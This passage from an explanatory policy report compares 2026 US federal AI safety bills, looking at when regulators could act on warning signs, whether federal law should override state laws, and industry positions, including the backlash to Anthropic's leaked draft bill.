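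The narrow test could delay action for months after a verifier sees warning signs, until someone can call a catastrophe imminent. By then the company may have given the model access to its most important systems. The SAFE draft would allow earlier action because it requires models to meet government standards before internal deployment. It would also give officials far more influence over ordinary development, so the quality of those standards would matter more.

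### Whether federal law should replace state law

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to have one set of rules. Obernolte's office promoted the July version of FRONTIER as "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). That version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, and its summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and enforced general laws.

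The three state laws are so similar that complying with all of them now costs a large developer little extra. The case for pre-emption would be stronger if dozens of states adopted different tests and deadlines. A single federal rule could also be stricter than the state laws it replaces, as FRONTIER would have been for the largest companies.

However, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress displaced state laws before federal evaluations were ready, people would have the protection of neither for a while. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal rules take effect, or by leaving stronger state laws in force, as the December bills do. Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, welcomed the room this leaves for Utah and other states to add their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline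 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### What the companies want

Many people in the industry have asked for government action. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Neither appeal specifies how much power the government should have over any one company.

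Anthropic's draft bill was more specific, and it disappointed many of the company's usual allies. On 16 October, Politico published a leaked copy of the draft, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. In June, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).
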